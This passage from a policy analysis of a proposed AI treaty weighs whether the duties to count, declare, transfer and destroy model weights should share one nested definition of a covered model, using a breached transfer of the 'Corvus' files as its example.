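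The objection is that separate definitions create gaps between the duties. Suppose a state receives half of Corvus in breach of the transfer rule. Under the table's arrangement, it need not declare that half if it cannot repair it. An inspector who later finds the files cannot infer a breach from the missing declaration, because the files may have been there since before the treaty. The inspector has to establish when they arrived and who sent them. With four definitions, a state could also argue that anything named in one article and missing from another was left out on purpose.

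A single broad definition with listed exemptions would avoid most of these problems. It would cover anything the drafters forgot, which fits Westover and Sheffield's preference for covering too much rather than too little. But it would burden the holders of many ordinary files until someone wrote the right exemptions. A limit on the number of models also cannot sensibly use the broadest definition, because every weight file and adapter would then count as a separate model.

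The four duties could differ but share one core definition of a covered model, with each row of the table including everything in the rows above it. A party would then have to declare whatever it counts, seek permission to transfer whatever it declares, and destroy all of it when the treaty requires. To close the gap in the example, the treaty could also require parties to declare all large fragments once, when it enters into force, and to report any they receive later. This would add paperwork for the few states and companies that hold parts of covered models, but not for someone fine-tuning a small public model to write in a regional dialect.
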